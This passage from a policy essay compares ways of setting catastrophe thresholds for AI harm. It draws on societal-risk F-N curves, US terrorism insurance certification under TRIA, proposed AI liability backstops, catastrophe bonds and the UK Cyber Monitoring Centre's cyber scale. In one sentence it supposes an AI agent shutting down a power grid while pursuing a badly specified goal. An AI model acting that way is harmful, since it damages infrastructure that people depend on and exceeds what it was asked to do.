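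The objection did not persuade HSE's officials to give up the curves. O'Donnell mentions it in a comparison of risk measures, but lists F-N curves as having no significant disadvantages and points to a 1998 note by Ian Hirst that considered the issue. He describes the curve as the generally accepted way to present societal risk. It also keeps information that a single total discards. A site expected to kill one person every year has the same expected deaths per year as one expected to kill 1,000 people once in 1,000 years, but the two need very different emergency plans.

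A better reply is that the line was meant only as a rough guide. HSE calls its criteria guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense", which would let an inspector take into account that a site had narrowly failed at one point and was safe everywhere else. That is a reasonable defence of how HSE used the line, but a weaker one if the line is written into a statute, because a company could then insist on the literal result.

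Evans and Verlander's alternative has a practical weakness too. If the regulator gives large accidents extra weight, developers can gain by splitting a project, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". Suppose an accident's weight is the square of its death toll. An application to build homes for 100 people who could all die in one explosion scores 10,000. If the builder submits ten applications for ten people each, and an official assesses each one separately, they score 100 each and 1,000 in total, so the measured risk falls by nine-tenths even though the same people live in the same place.

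Plain expected deaths don't have this flaw, because the expected deaths from a project's parts always add up to the total for the whole project. HSE moved in that direction in its circular, which tells inspectors to base their ALARP judgments on expected deaths without giving large accidents extra weight. This conceded much of the objection. But a developer can still divide a project to keep each part below a fixed threshold. To address this, HSA proposes to advise against a development if it and similar ones nearby would together create an unacceptable risk.

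### Expected deaths, and what happens without an upper bound

Adding up F(N) on the F-N curve for every value of N from one upwards gives the expected number of deaths per year. An accident that kills three people enters the sum three times, once for each person it kills, because it counts as an accident with at least one death, with at least two, and with at least three.

This holds for the chemical works. Its F is 2,260 for the first two values of N, 260 for the next eight, 60 for the next 50 and 10 for the last 140. Adding F over all 200 values gives 4,520 + 2,080 + 3,000 + 1,400, or 11,000 deaths per million years. Multiplying each accident's frequency by its deaths and adding the results gives the same total, 4,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 2,000.

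Regulators can therefore limit total expected deaths directly as well as drawing a line. The Irish regulator, HSA, proposes to do both, with a cap of 10,000 expected off-site deaths per million years. A single accident on the British line would contribute exactly that many, whatever its size. The chemical works passes the line but exceeds the cap, so HSA would advise planners against it.

A site whose whole curve follows the line F = 0.01/N has a larger total, which depends on where the curve stops. The total is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/M), where M is the largest possible death toll. The sum in brackets (the harmonic series) grows without limit as M increases.

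| Largest possible accident (M) | Expected deaths per year on the line |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.075 |
| 1 million | 0.144 |
| 8 billion | 0.234 |

This dependence seems to have affected HSE's own figures. Its circular set the upper boundary for a site's societal risk at 75,000 and the lower boundary at 520, although the lower one was supposed to be 100 times smaller, which would be 750. HSE does not show its working, but the figures fit expected deaths per million years if the upper line is summed up to 1,000 deaths and the lower line only up to 100.

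Choosing M is a modest problem for a chemical site. A gas cloud thins out as it spreads, so engineers can draw a circle around the tank and count the people inside it. The count may be 300 or 3,000, far below the world's population of 8 billion.

Some of the harms that worry AI legislators have no such circle, so the only certain upper bound on deaths is the world's population. A pathogen made with a model's help could spread from person to person across borders, and a cyberattack could reach every hospital that uses the same software.

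Total expected deaths grow by only about 0.023 per year for each tenfold increase in M, so removing the bound does not by itself make the line far too permissive. But on a line that runs to 8 billion deaths, accidents with more than 1,000 deaths account for over two-thirds of the expected total. A developer could carefully study every accident up to that size and still miss most of the risk that the line allows. Nobody has any records of the larger accidents. For an event that killed everyone, the British line would allow a frequency of one in 800 billion years, almost 60 times the age of the universe. No test could show whether a developer had met that limit.

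A steeper slope solves the mathematical problem but makes the practical one worse. For any exponent above 1, the sum stays below a fixed limit however large M becomes. With the Dutch formula extended down to one death, that limit is about 0.0016 deaths per year, and very large accidents contribute almost nothing to the sum. But the developer would have to show that an accident with 1,000 deaths happens less than once in a billion years, and one with a million deaths less than once in a million billion years.

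Hong Kong's planners instead end their F-N line at 1,000 deaths and treat any larger accident as unacceptable at any frequency. A chemical company can satisfy that rule by storing less gas, or the government can keep new housing away from the tank. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to show that no use of its model could ever contribute to more than 1,000 deaths, rather than estimate how often that would happen. This is harder to prove for a general-purpose system than for a tank of known size.

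## The view that an official should declare the event: terrorism insurance

Engineers can estimate how often a chlorine tank will rupture, but past terrorist attacks are a poor guide to the next one because terrorists choose their targets and change their plans when guards appear. Whether an event counts as terrorism depends on motive. A warehouse fire does the same damage whether a cheated business partner or a member of an armed group set it, but only the second case is terrorism, and investigators may need months to find out who set it.

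Several governments that promise to bear part of the insured losses from terrorism therefore have an official decide, after an event, whether it qualifies. Nobody has to estimate a probability in advance, and the official can consider evidence about motive, some of it secret, that an insurer would never see. But people who have suffered a loss must wait for a decision they can't predict.

### Why the US government became a backstop

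Before September 2001, a standard commercial insurance policy in the United States covered terrorism, as Hemenway (2026) recounts in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, paid almost $8 billion in claims for the September 11 attacks, according to its letter in the Congressional Record (2026). Afterwards, most insurers stopped offering terrorism cover or charged a great deal for it. Many banks wouldn't lend on a building without it, and commercial rebuilding in New York stalled.

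Under the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (TRIA), the U.S. federal government reimburses insurers for part of what they pay after a terrorist attack, if the attack is costly enough. The Act also requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on essentially the same terms as their other cover, though customers may decline it. For example, an insurer that covers accidental fires must also offer to cover fires that terrorists start, according to APPA, a trade group for public power utilities.

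Insurers don't have to offer terrorism cover for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, according to NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers. Help with weapons of these kinds is the first item on California's list of dangerous AI conduct.

### What counts as an act of terrorism

The Secretary of the Treasury decides whether to certify an event, after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. An event must meet five conditions:

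1. It was violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure.
2. It caused damage in the United States, or to certain US aircraft, ships or diplomatic missions abroad.
3. One or more individuals committed it as part of an effort to coerce the US population, or to influence the government by coercion.
4. It caused more than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses.
5. It was not part of a war declared by Congress. (Workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work, is exempt from this condition.)

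The condition about motive was once narrower. A 2002 bill in the U.S. Senate required the attackers to be acting for a foreign person or interest, and so did the Act until Congress removed the requirement in 2007.

When an event meets these conditions, the Act allows the Secretary to certify it but does not require it. The decision is final and no court may review it, according to the U.S. Treasury's *TRIA Consolidated Statute*. In the original text, Congress also forbade the Secretary to delegate the decision.

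The $5 million floor keeps the Treasury from having to review every small bombing. According to Lexaris's copy of the rules, losses count towards it even if the policyholder declined terrorism cover, so whether an attack reaches the floor depends on its size rather than on how much the government would pay. California's $1 billion threshold for AI harm is 200 times higher.

But the floor counts only monetary losses in some kinds of insurance, excluding life and health. If a gunman killed 30 people in a public park, the attack could fall below the floor, while a bomb that wrecked an empty office block could easily exceed it.

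### One attack, step by step

Suppose extremists who want Congress to repeal a law set off a truck bomb beside a port terminal. The bomb causes $1.1 billion in property and casualty losses, of which $200 million falls on owners who had declined terrorism cover. The attackers' messages show their motive, the damage is far above $5 million, and the Secretary certifies the attack.

Federal money is released only if the attack is certified and the insurance industry's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the calendar year. NAMIC compares this threshold to a light switch because it has no effect on anyone's share once it is passed. The insured losses here are $900 million, so they exceed the threshold.

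Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the previous year in the kinds of insurance the Act covers. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Insurer | Insured loss | Last year's premiums | Deductible | Loss above deductible | Government pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
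| A | 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 240 | 260 |
| B | 300 | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| C | 100 | 150 | 30 | 70 | 56 | 44 |
| Total | 900 | | | | 296 | 604 |

Insurer B loses three times as much as insurer C and gets nothing, because it is large enough to absorb the loss. The deductible therefore adjusts severity to the size of the company bearing the loss, which none of the AI thresholds do.

The Treasury must later recover 140 percent of its $296 million, or about $414 million, through a surcharge on commercial policyholders across the country. Recovery is optional only if the attack is so large that the insurers' own share exceeds an industry-wide amount, which has been above $40 billion in recent years. The recovery requirement probably explains why the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the 2026 renewal bill, printed in the Congressional Record, expects the bill to add several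 billion dollars to both spending and revenue and to reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion overall.

Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more. If attacks caused $150 billion of insured losses, policyholders would on average recover about two-thirds of their losses, unless Congress voted more money.

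### Boston, where nobody declared anything

The programme has never made a payment. *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Mike Flood, calls this fortunate. The United States has suffered terrorist attacks since 2002, as APPA notes, but no Secretary has certified any of them, so the steps above are untested.

The closest thing to a test was the Boston Marathon bombing on April 15, 2013, when two brothers set off two homemade bombs near the finish line, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The Treasury never certified the bombing as an act of terrorism, although President Barack Obama called it an act of terror the day after the attack and federal prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction.

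The likely reason is the $5 million floor. Most of the cost was medical treatment, which health insurers largely covered, and reported property and casualty losses were well below $5 million. On those figures, the Secretary could not have certified the bombing, whether or not officials considered it terrorism.

The Treasury did not promptly say so, and its silence mattered because many insurance contracts depended on certification. For example, one restaurant inside the police cordon might have declined terrorism cover, so its policy excluded certified acts of terrorism and would pay only if the Treasury did not certify the event. Another might have bought cover for certified acts under a policy that excluded any other terrorism, so it would be paid only if the Treasury did certify the event. Neither owner could be sure of being paid while the question was open, and a formal decision either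 way would have left one of them unpaid.

Congress responded in 2015 by telling the Treasury to study the certification process and then write rules on its timing. Under those rules the Treasury must publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review, but it has no deadline for finishing one.

### The 2026 renewal

The programme expires at the end of 2027. In January 2026, Flood and a colleague introduced the *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which would extend the programme to 2034. Their first draft raised the certification floor from $5 million to $25 million. The version the House passed on June 29, by 373 votes to 15, raises it to $10 million, and only for attacks in 2029 or later.

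Flood told the House that the new figure keeps pace with inflation. That is about right, because US consumer prices have risen roughly 80 percent since 2002 and will rise further by 2029.

The House bill would also give the Secretary 90 days from the public notice to certify an attack, after which it could no longer be certified. If there is too little information, the Secretary could extend the review to at most a year after the damage occurred. (The text counts the year from the date of the damage, although Emanuel Cleaver, who managed the debate for the Democrats, described the extension as an additional 365 days.) The Treasury would have to list each reviewed attack in a regular report and briefly explain why it had not certified the attack.

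These deadlines would not necessarily have helped in Boston. In the bill, the 30-day notice period starts when the Secretary begins a review, although Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes it as starting when the attack occurs. Nothing forces the Secretary to begin a review, and the Secretary may announce that an attack is not under review but doesn't have to. A future Treasury could therefore stay silent about a small bombing for as long as Treasury did about the marathon bombing.

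Cleaver also cited reports that an employee of the federal disaster agency had decided who could get aid on the basis of a political yard sign, and said the bill was designed to prevent anything similar in the insurance programme. Deadlines and published reasons make a biased decision easier to notice, but they don't allow anyone to overturn it, since the bill keeps the bar on court review.

Legislators showed little interest in moving more of the cost to insurers. Hermann reports that the House Financial Services Committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have raised the programme trigger to $250 million, cut the federal share to 70 percent and ordered a study of charging insurers an annual fee. Insurers currently pay nothing in advance for the federal coverage.

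The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). It also runs to 2034, but the chambers differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The version introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the programme and move the dates for recovering federal money, but leave the $5 million floor and the certification process unchanged. After the Senate vote, the chambers still had to agree on one text.

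Senators had also offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which summarises only the provisions on Asia.

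### Britain and Australia

Britain's scheme has been used far more. Insurers set up Pool Re in 1993, after a bomb planted by the Irish Republican Army devastated part of the City of London and reinsurers withdrew their cover. Pool Re is a mutual company that reinsures its members against terrorism. Members pay premiums in advance, and the Treasury promises to lend Pool Re money if its fund runs out. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims, mostly for bombings in the 1990s, without needing a Treasury loan.

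The British Treasury must certify an event before Pool Re pays. If it refuses, a tribunal can decide instead, so the Treasury, which might have to fund the payout, doesn't make the final decision. The US Treasury Secretary has a similar conflict of interest, but the Secretary's decision is final.

A declaration is of little use if the contract doesn't cover the loss. After attackers killed eight people at London Bridge and Borough Market in June 2017, police closed the market for more than a week. The attack was clearly terrorism, but many traders couldn't claim for lost sales because they had suffered no physical damage. Parliament changed the law in 2019 so that Pool Re could cover such losses.

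Under a 2003 Australian law, the Treasurer can declare a terrorist incident after consulting the Attorney-General. The declaration cancels the terrorism exclusions in the commercial policies the law covers, so insurers have to treat the damage like any other. Insurers can buy reinsurance from a government pool, and if losses threaten to exceed what the pool and the government can pay, the Treasurer can reduce every payout by a set percentage.

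The first declaration followed the siege of the Lindt Café in Sydney in December 2014, in which a gunman held 18 people hostage and two of them died. The Treasurer declared it a terrorist incident a month later. Insurers could pay the small claims without the pool's help, but the declaration meant that businesses in the closed streets knew whether they were covered. In the US, where losses must exceed $5 million for an event to be certified, the same siege would probably have gone uncertified, as the Boston bombing did.

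### Could an AI disaster qualify?

Most AI disasters would fail TRIA's test of motive. A group that used a model to plan a bombing could meet it. But if an AI agent shut down a power grid while pursuing a badly specified goal, no individual would have committed the act, and nobody would have been trying to coerce the government. The test would also exclude a criminal who used a model to cripple hospitals for ransom, unless the demand was political.

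Cyberattacks already present some of these problems. According to Hermann, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2025 that cyberterrorism might not readily meet the criteria for certification. Many cyberattacks may not be violent or dangerous enough, their purpose may be unclear, and it may be hard to show that the damage occurred in the United States. The auditors suggested that any federal response to cyberterrorism might need to be a separate programme with clearer triggers.

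A backstop for AI would need a different test too, presumably whether a model had contributed enough to the harm. Part of the argument for an official decision would carry over. Instead of intelligence files, the evidence would be a developer's logs and test results, and an official with the power to demand them could learn things an insurer couldn't. An official could also recognise a kind of disaster that nobody had thought to list in a contract.

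US nuclear law constrains this kind of declaration more tightly. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits and pools the liability of reactor operators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which stops operators from using certain legal defences against victims. The commission's rules require both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage, such as radiation injuries that kill or hospitalise at least five people off the site within 30 days. These written criteria limit the commission's discretion, but they also excluded a near-disaster. The commission found that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power, did not qualify.

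### Proposals for a public AI backstop

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, has made the most detailed proposal, in two 2024 papers. In one, he draws on nuclear law to argue that developers should be liable for "critical AI occurrences", which he defines as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove negligence. Only the developer would be liable, up to a limit, and it would have to insure itself against this liability. Including near misses avoids the Three Mile Island problem, but someone would then have to judge what could easily have happened.

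The companion paper deals with losses too large for any insurer, including human extinction. Threatening to sue a company over such losses has little effect, because the company couldn't pay and there might be no court left to hear the case. Trout proposes that the government indemnify developers for these risks and charge each one a compulsory fee based on how risky its activities are.

The fees would depend on surveys of experts, including the developers themselves, who have a reason to give low estimates. To counter this, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, including that the experts don't coordinate their answers, those who expect the others to be honest get the best expected score by being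 honest themselves. The assumption about coordination may not hold for a handful of companies that all want low fees.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing, which gives more to projects that many developers support. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the total. If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million in all, because the roots (in millions) add up to 4, and 4 squared is 16. The project would receive only $4 million if one developer gave the whole $4 million.

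A rival approach relies on courts instead of a government official. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, also argued in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. Developers would then pay for extreme risks when smaller accidents happen, while they can still afford to. This works only if a model causes a smaller harm before it causes a very large one.

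An informal backstop may exist anyway. In a November 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the federal government is in effect the insurer of last resort when something gets big enough. He later said he meant disasters such as a large AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure, and did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. But if everyone expects a rescue, developers already get part of the benefit of a backstop without paying a fee or accepting any conditions.

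### Whether a backstop makes developers careless

The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. This is a fairly minor problem for terrorism insurance, because the owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack. It would be a bigger problem for AI, because a developer has a great deal of influence over whether its model causes a disaster.

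Suppose a developer can spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The safeguard prevents $100 million of expected losses a year, so a developer that would have to pay for the whole disaster should buy it. Now suppose the government promises to pay 80 percent of the part of any loss above $1 billion. The developer would then pay only $2.8 billion for the disaster, and the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by only $28 million a year. Since that is less than the safeguard costs, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

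The objection is weaker for a company that couldn't have paid for the damage anyway. If the developer is worth only $3 billion, bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount, so even without a backstop the safeguard would save it only $30 million a year, too little to justify buying it. A backstop therefore weakens the incentives of the richest developers most, and a sensible one would cover only losses above what each company could pay. TRIA's deductible roughly follows this rule, since it grows with an insurer's premiums.

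A fee based on risk could fully restore the incentive. In the example, the government's share of the disaster is $7.2 billion, so a fair fee would be $144 million a year without the safeguard and $72 million with it. The developer would save $72 million in fees and $28 million in its own expected losses, which is the full $100 million. TRIA's surcharge doesn't do this, because careful and careless policyholders pay the same rate. The government could also make safeguards a condition of cover, as the Government Accountability Office recommended for any cyber programme.

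But the fee works only if the government can tell a 2 percent risk from a 1 percent risk. Officials can declare a disaster afterwards without estimating how likely it was, but to charge for the promise in advance, they need the kind of probability estimate that is so hard to make for terrorism, which is why terrorism was so hard to insure.

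## The view that measured losses should decide: catastrophe and cyber insurance

After the Boston Marathon bombing, some business owners could not tell whether they were covered, because their policies depended on a decision that the US Treasury never made. Hurricanes rarely cause this uncertainty. Insurers and investors often tie hurricane contracts to a number that a third party measures, such as total insured damage or the air pressure at the storm's centre, and nobody has to determine who was responsible for the storm.

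Two parties who might argue for years about motive can agree to accept an outsider's loss figure before either knows who will benefit from it. This should appeal even more for AI, because after an accident the developer, the company that deployed the model and the user could each blame the other two. But somebody still has to decide which losses to count and which of them belong to the same event, and those decisions tend to bring back arguments about cause.

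### How insurers recognise a catastrophe

In the United States, an event becomes a catastrophe for insurers when Property Claim Services (PCS), a commercial data service, gives it a serial number. PCS must expect the event to cause insured losses above $25 million, affect most of the insurance market, and produce a large number of claims, as its head of commercial strategy explains in Artemis' *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*. A fire that destroys one $300 million factory would not qualify, because only a few insurers would pay for it.

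PCS collects loss figures from about 150 insurers and scales them up to the whole market. For example, if insurers with 80 percent of the market report $1 billion of damage to homes and possessions, PCS estimates the total at $1.25 billion. It usually publishes a first estimate about two weeks after the event, according to *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, a guide from its parent company, Verisk. For the largest events, it repeats the survey, generally until two results in a row agree. That took four months for Hurricane Irene and about 24 months for Hurricane Katrina, partly because lawsuits that could change the Katrina total were still pending.

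PCS was already using the $25 million threshold when Claims Journal (2005) reported on it. US consumer prices have since risen by roughly 70 percent, so an adjusted threshold would now be about $43 million. Because PCS has not adjusted it, smaller and smaller storms count as catastrophes. PCS's threshold is $2 billion for Japan and $250 million for cyber catastrophes, according to Verisk. These thresholds reflect which events PCS's customers want to track, so they are poor evidence of how much harm a society should regard as catastrophic.

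Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, keeps a worldwide list of catastrophes for its *sigma* research series. An event qualifies if it reaches any one of the thresholds below. The 2010 figures come from Swiss Re and the 2025 figures from Swiss Re Institute's *sigma No 1/2026* (2026).

| Measure | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss, shipping disaster | $17.4 million | $27.4 million |
| Insured loss, aviation disaster | $34.8 million | $54.9 million |
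| Insured loss, other events | $43.3 million | $68.1 million |
| Total economic loss | $86.5 million | $136.3 million |
| Dead or missing | 20 | 20 |
| Injured | 50 | 50 |
| Homeless | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The money thresholds rose by about 57 percent in 15 years, while the casualty thresholds stayed the same. This is a sensible way to maintain a classification that uses both, because only the money thresholds need adjusting for inflation.

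The list is meant for statistics, so its thresholds can be low. Swiss Re Institute counted 280 catastrophes in 2025, 90 of them man-made. Its threshold of 50 injured is close to California's casualty threshold, but its economic-loss threshold is about a seventh of California's $1 billion.

Swiss Re's insured losses leave out liability claims, which are claims that someone else caused the harm. Swiss Re Institute explains that this speeds up the count but tends to understate the cost of man-made disasters. The omission would be serious for AI, because people harmed by a model would often sue its developer or the company that used it. The economic total has a similar gap, since it includes lost business only where physical damage caused the interruption. If a faulty model stopped work at 1,000 companies without breaking anything, it would add little or nothing to either total.

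### When a catastrophe bond pays

An insurer or a government that fears a very large loss can arrange a catastrophe bond. Investors put up money and earn high interest. If the bond's trigger is met before the bond matures, they lose some or all of their money to the insurer or government. Otherwise they get it back.

The main types of trigger differ in how quickly they can pay and how closely the payment follows the actual loss.

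| Trigger | What someone measures | Speed | Mismatch with the real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The insurer's own claims | Slow, sometimes years | Small |
| Industry loss | Insured losses across the whole market, often as PCS estimates them | Weeks to many months | Moderate |
| Parametric | A physical reading, such as wind speed, air pressure or earthquake magnitude | Days or weeks | Can be large |

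Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Suppose an insurer is covered by a bond that pays it $100 million if a hurricane causes industry losses above $10 billion. If a storm hits the towns where the insurer has most of its customers, it could lose $300 million and receive nothing from the bond because industry losses reached only $9.5 billion. A storm that caused $11 billion of losses elsewhere could bring the insurer the full $100 million even if it lost very little, unless the contract also required the insurer to have suffered a certain loss itself.

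An indemnity trigger avoids this problem but creates others. Investors have to trust the insurer's claims records, and the insurer has less reason to resist doubtful claims once investors are paying for them. Investors' money may also stay locked up until adjusters have settled enough of the claims.

In 2024 the World Bank issued a $150 million bond for Jamaica with a parametric trigger, meaning it would pay if a hurricane's central air pressure fell low enough within defined zones around the island. That July, Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica, killed several people and cut power to much of the country. The bond paid nothing because the pressure in the relevant zones had not fallen far enough. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa struck as a Category 5 storm with much lower pressure, and the World Bank announced a full payout within weeks.

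The lack of a bond payout for Beryl was not necessarily a failure, because the government had bought the bond for the worst storms and a regional insurance scheme did pay it a smaller sum. But a Jamaican who lost a roof in July 2024 would have found it hard to see why air pressure mattered. The full payout for Melissa covered less than 2 percent of the damage, which the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated at $8.8 billion, so even a reliable trigger was of limited help.

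AI has no obvious equivalent of air pressure. An insurer could measure how long a widely used model was offline, or how many computers a runaway agent had taken over. Either measure would work for some disasters but be useless for others, such as an epidemic that began with a model's advice.

### One event or thousands

Insurance contracts often set both deductibles and limits per event, so the payout depends on the number of events. This matters most when many people each suffer a modest loss.

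Suppose an AI bookkeeping agent makes the same mistake at 1,000 small companies, and each loses $200,000. One insurer covers all the losses, which total $200 million. It has reinsurance (insurance for insurers) that pays up to $100 million of the losses above $50 million from each event. If the mistakes count as one event, the reinsurer pays $100 million. If they count as 1,000 events, each loss is far below $50 million and the reinsurer pays nothing.

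Reinsurance contracts for natural disasters usually define a single event with an "hours clause". All the wind damage from a storm within a fixed period, commonly 72 hours, counts as one event, and the insurer can often choose when the period starts. The cut-off is arbitrary, since a slow storm can still do damage on the fourth day, but it is easy to apply.

Other contracts group losses by cause, and the result depends heavily on the exact wording. In a 1996 case, the House of Lords said that an "event" happens at a particular time, in a particular place and in a particular way, whereas a "cause" can be broader, such as a continuing state of affairs. The 1,000 bookkeeping mistakes might therefore be 1,000 events, but a clause that grouped losses by their originating cause could combine them, since they all came from one flaw in the agent.

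The insurance payout for the attack on the World Trade Center depended on this kind of wording. The leaseholder, Larry Silverstein, had arranged about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence. Everyone agreed on what had happened and who had done it, but not on whether two aircraft hitting two towers counted as one occurrence or two. Some insurers had agreed to a form that treated all losses from one series of similar causes as a single occurrence, and a jury found in 2004 that they owed for one. Other insurers had used a form that did not define "occurrence", and a second jury found that they owed for two.

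An hours clause would suit AI badly, because a flawed model can repeat a mistake for months before anyone notices. Grouping losses by cause would fit better, but it could combine a very wide range of losses into one event. If two companies suffer losses because they used the same version of a model, that looks like one event. It is less clear whether the losses are one event if the companies used different models that had learned the same error from the same training data. California's single-incident rule leaves such questions open.

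### Lloyd's and attacks by states

Cyber insurance is the closest established market to insurance for AI. A single piece of software can fail or come under attack in thousands of places at once. Cyber insurers first tried to draw their line based on who was responsible.

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. Several refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war and the US and British governments had blamed the Russian military. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack like this on a company outside any fighting. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

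Lloyd's responded to this type of risk with a market bulletin in August 2022. From March 31, 2023, its insurers had to put exclusions in every new or renewed standalone cyber policy. At a minimum, each policy had to:

- exclude losses from war, if it had no separate war exclusion;
- exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities;
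- make clear whether it still covered computers outside the affected state;
- set out a robust basis for attributing an attack to a state;
- define its key terms clearly.

The second requirement sets a severity threshold, but Lloyd's did not quantify "significantly impair". The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the market's underwriters, published model clauses that add some detail. In one set, the main evidence for attribution is whether the government of the country where the computers are located has blamed another state. Until it does, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. Governments can take months to blame anyone publicly and sometimes choose not to, so the policyholder could still be left waiting for an official to assign blame.

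In Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*, Ed Lewis, a lawyer who advises on cyber risk, described the market's exclusion clauses as a "lawyer's dream". He and his colleagues concluded that the scale of an attack mattered more than which country was behind it. They have a good case, because insurers exclude state-backed attacks largely out of concern that the losses could be too big for them, and a shutdown of a country's banks would cost them just as much whether a criminal gang or a foreign army caused it.

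### A hurricane scale for cyberattacks

Lewis's group worked out an alternative, and the insurance industry set up an independent non-profit, the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), to run it. Since February 2025, the centre has rated major cyber events in Britain on a scale modelled on the one for hurricanes. Its technical committee, chaired by Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the final decision on each rating.

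The committee places each event on a grid according to the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations and the total loss. The total includes interrupted business, response costs and extortion payments, but not regulators' fines or payments to customers as an apology, according to IT Brew (2025). The top rating, Category 5, requires more than 136,000 affected organisations and more than £5 billion of losses. At those minimums, about one in 20 of Britain's registered businesses would lose an average of roughly £37,000 each.

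Accounts of the bottom of the scale differ. Computer Weekly puts Category 1 below £100 million, while SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* has it starting at £100 million. The scale also has a Category 0.

The centre's first public rating covered attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op in April 2025. Ransomware disrupted both companies, and M&S lost around £1.3 million a day while it couldn't sell online. The committee put the total cost at £270 million to £440 million, including losses at suppliers, and rated the attacks as a single Category 2 event.

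The centre combined the M&S and Co-op attacks because one group had claimed both, they came close together, and the methods were similar. These reasons resemble the criteria in a grouping clause. Harrods reported an attack at about the same time, but the centre left it out for lack of information about its cause and impact, according to Retail Systems' *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event*. The grouping probably didn't change the category, because M&S alone expected a cost of about £300 million, but it could have if the losses had been larger. The centre was meant to make the attacker's identity irrelevant, yet it used that identity in deciding what counted as one attack.

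The second rating was for an August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production for weeks. More than 5,000 organisations suffered losses, many of them suppliers whose orders disappeared. The centre estimated the cost at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, the highest for any cyberattack on the UK economy, and rated the attack Category 3. Category 3 corresponded to losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025).

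The estimate came from a model rather than a count of invoices. Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026) reports that four to six people, led by two actuaries, worked on it full time for over a month. Jaguar Land Rover could not comment, so they used public data and spoke to its suppliers. The committee then tested the findings in a half-day workshop. The range is well inside the Category 3 band, so moderate errors wouldn't have changed the category. If the range had been £4 billion to £6 billion, the committee's judgment might have decided whether thousands of policies paid.

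The centre aims to report within 30 days. Its retail assessment took about eight weeks from the attacks, and its Jaguar Land Rover assessment took at least seven weeks. Those waits are long for a shop with no income, though far shorter than Merck's.

Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, argues that insurers should use the categories in their contracts. A cyber policy could exclude Category 5 events in one sentence instead of the pages of legal language it needs today, and a reinsurance contract or public backstop could start to pay at a given category. He also points to a US federal fund for responding to cyberattacks that had never spent its money, partly because officials found its criteria hard to assess. Martin has made a similar complaint about the British government's £1.5 billion loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover, which he called an unfortunate precedent because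 it came "without clear criteria", according to SC Magazine UK's *UK watchdog raises concerns over Jaguar Land Rover's cyber bailout*.

The scale measures only economic harm, so two attacks that did other kinds of harm received low trial ratings. In 2023, criminals exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit and exposed the personal data of around 64 million people. The centre judged the economic impact on Britain close to negligible. The centre rated a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests blood for London hospitals, only Category 2. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death, which the scale does not count.

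Martin defends giving little weight to lost data. He says most people would rather lose control of their personal data than lose access to medical care, yet when criminals disrupted Ireland's health service in 2021, the service did not have to notify regulators until patient data appeared online. He is right that a data leak can attract too much attention. But his example involves cancelled cancer surgery, and a scale in pounds measures that harm only by the cost of rescheduling the surgery.

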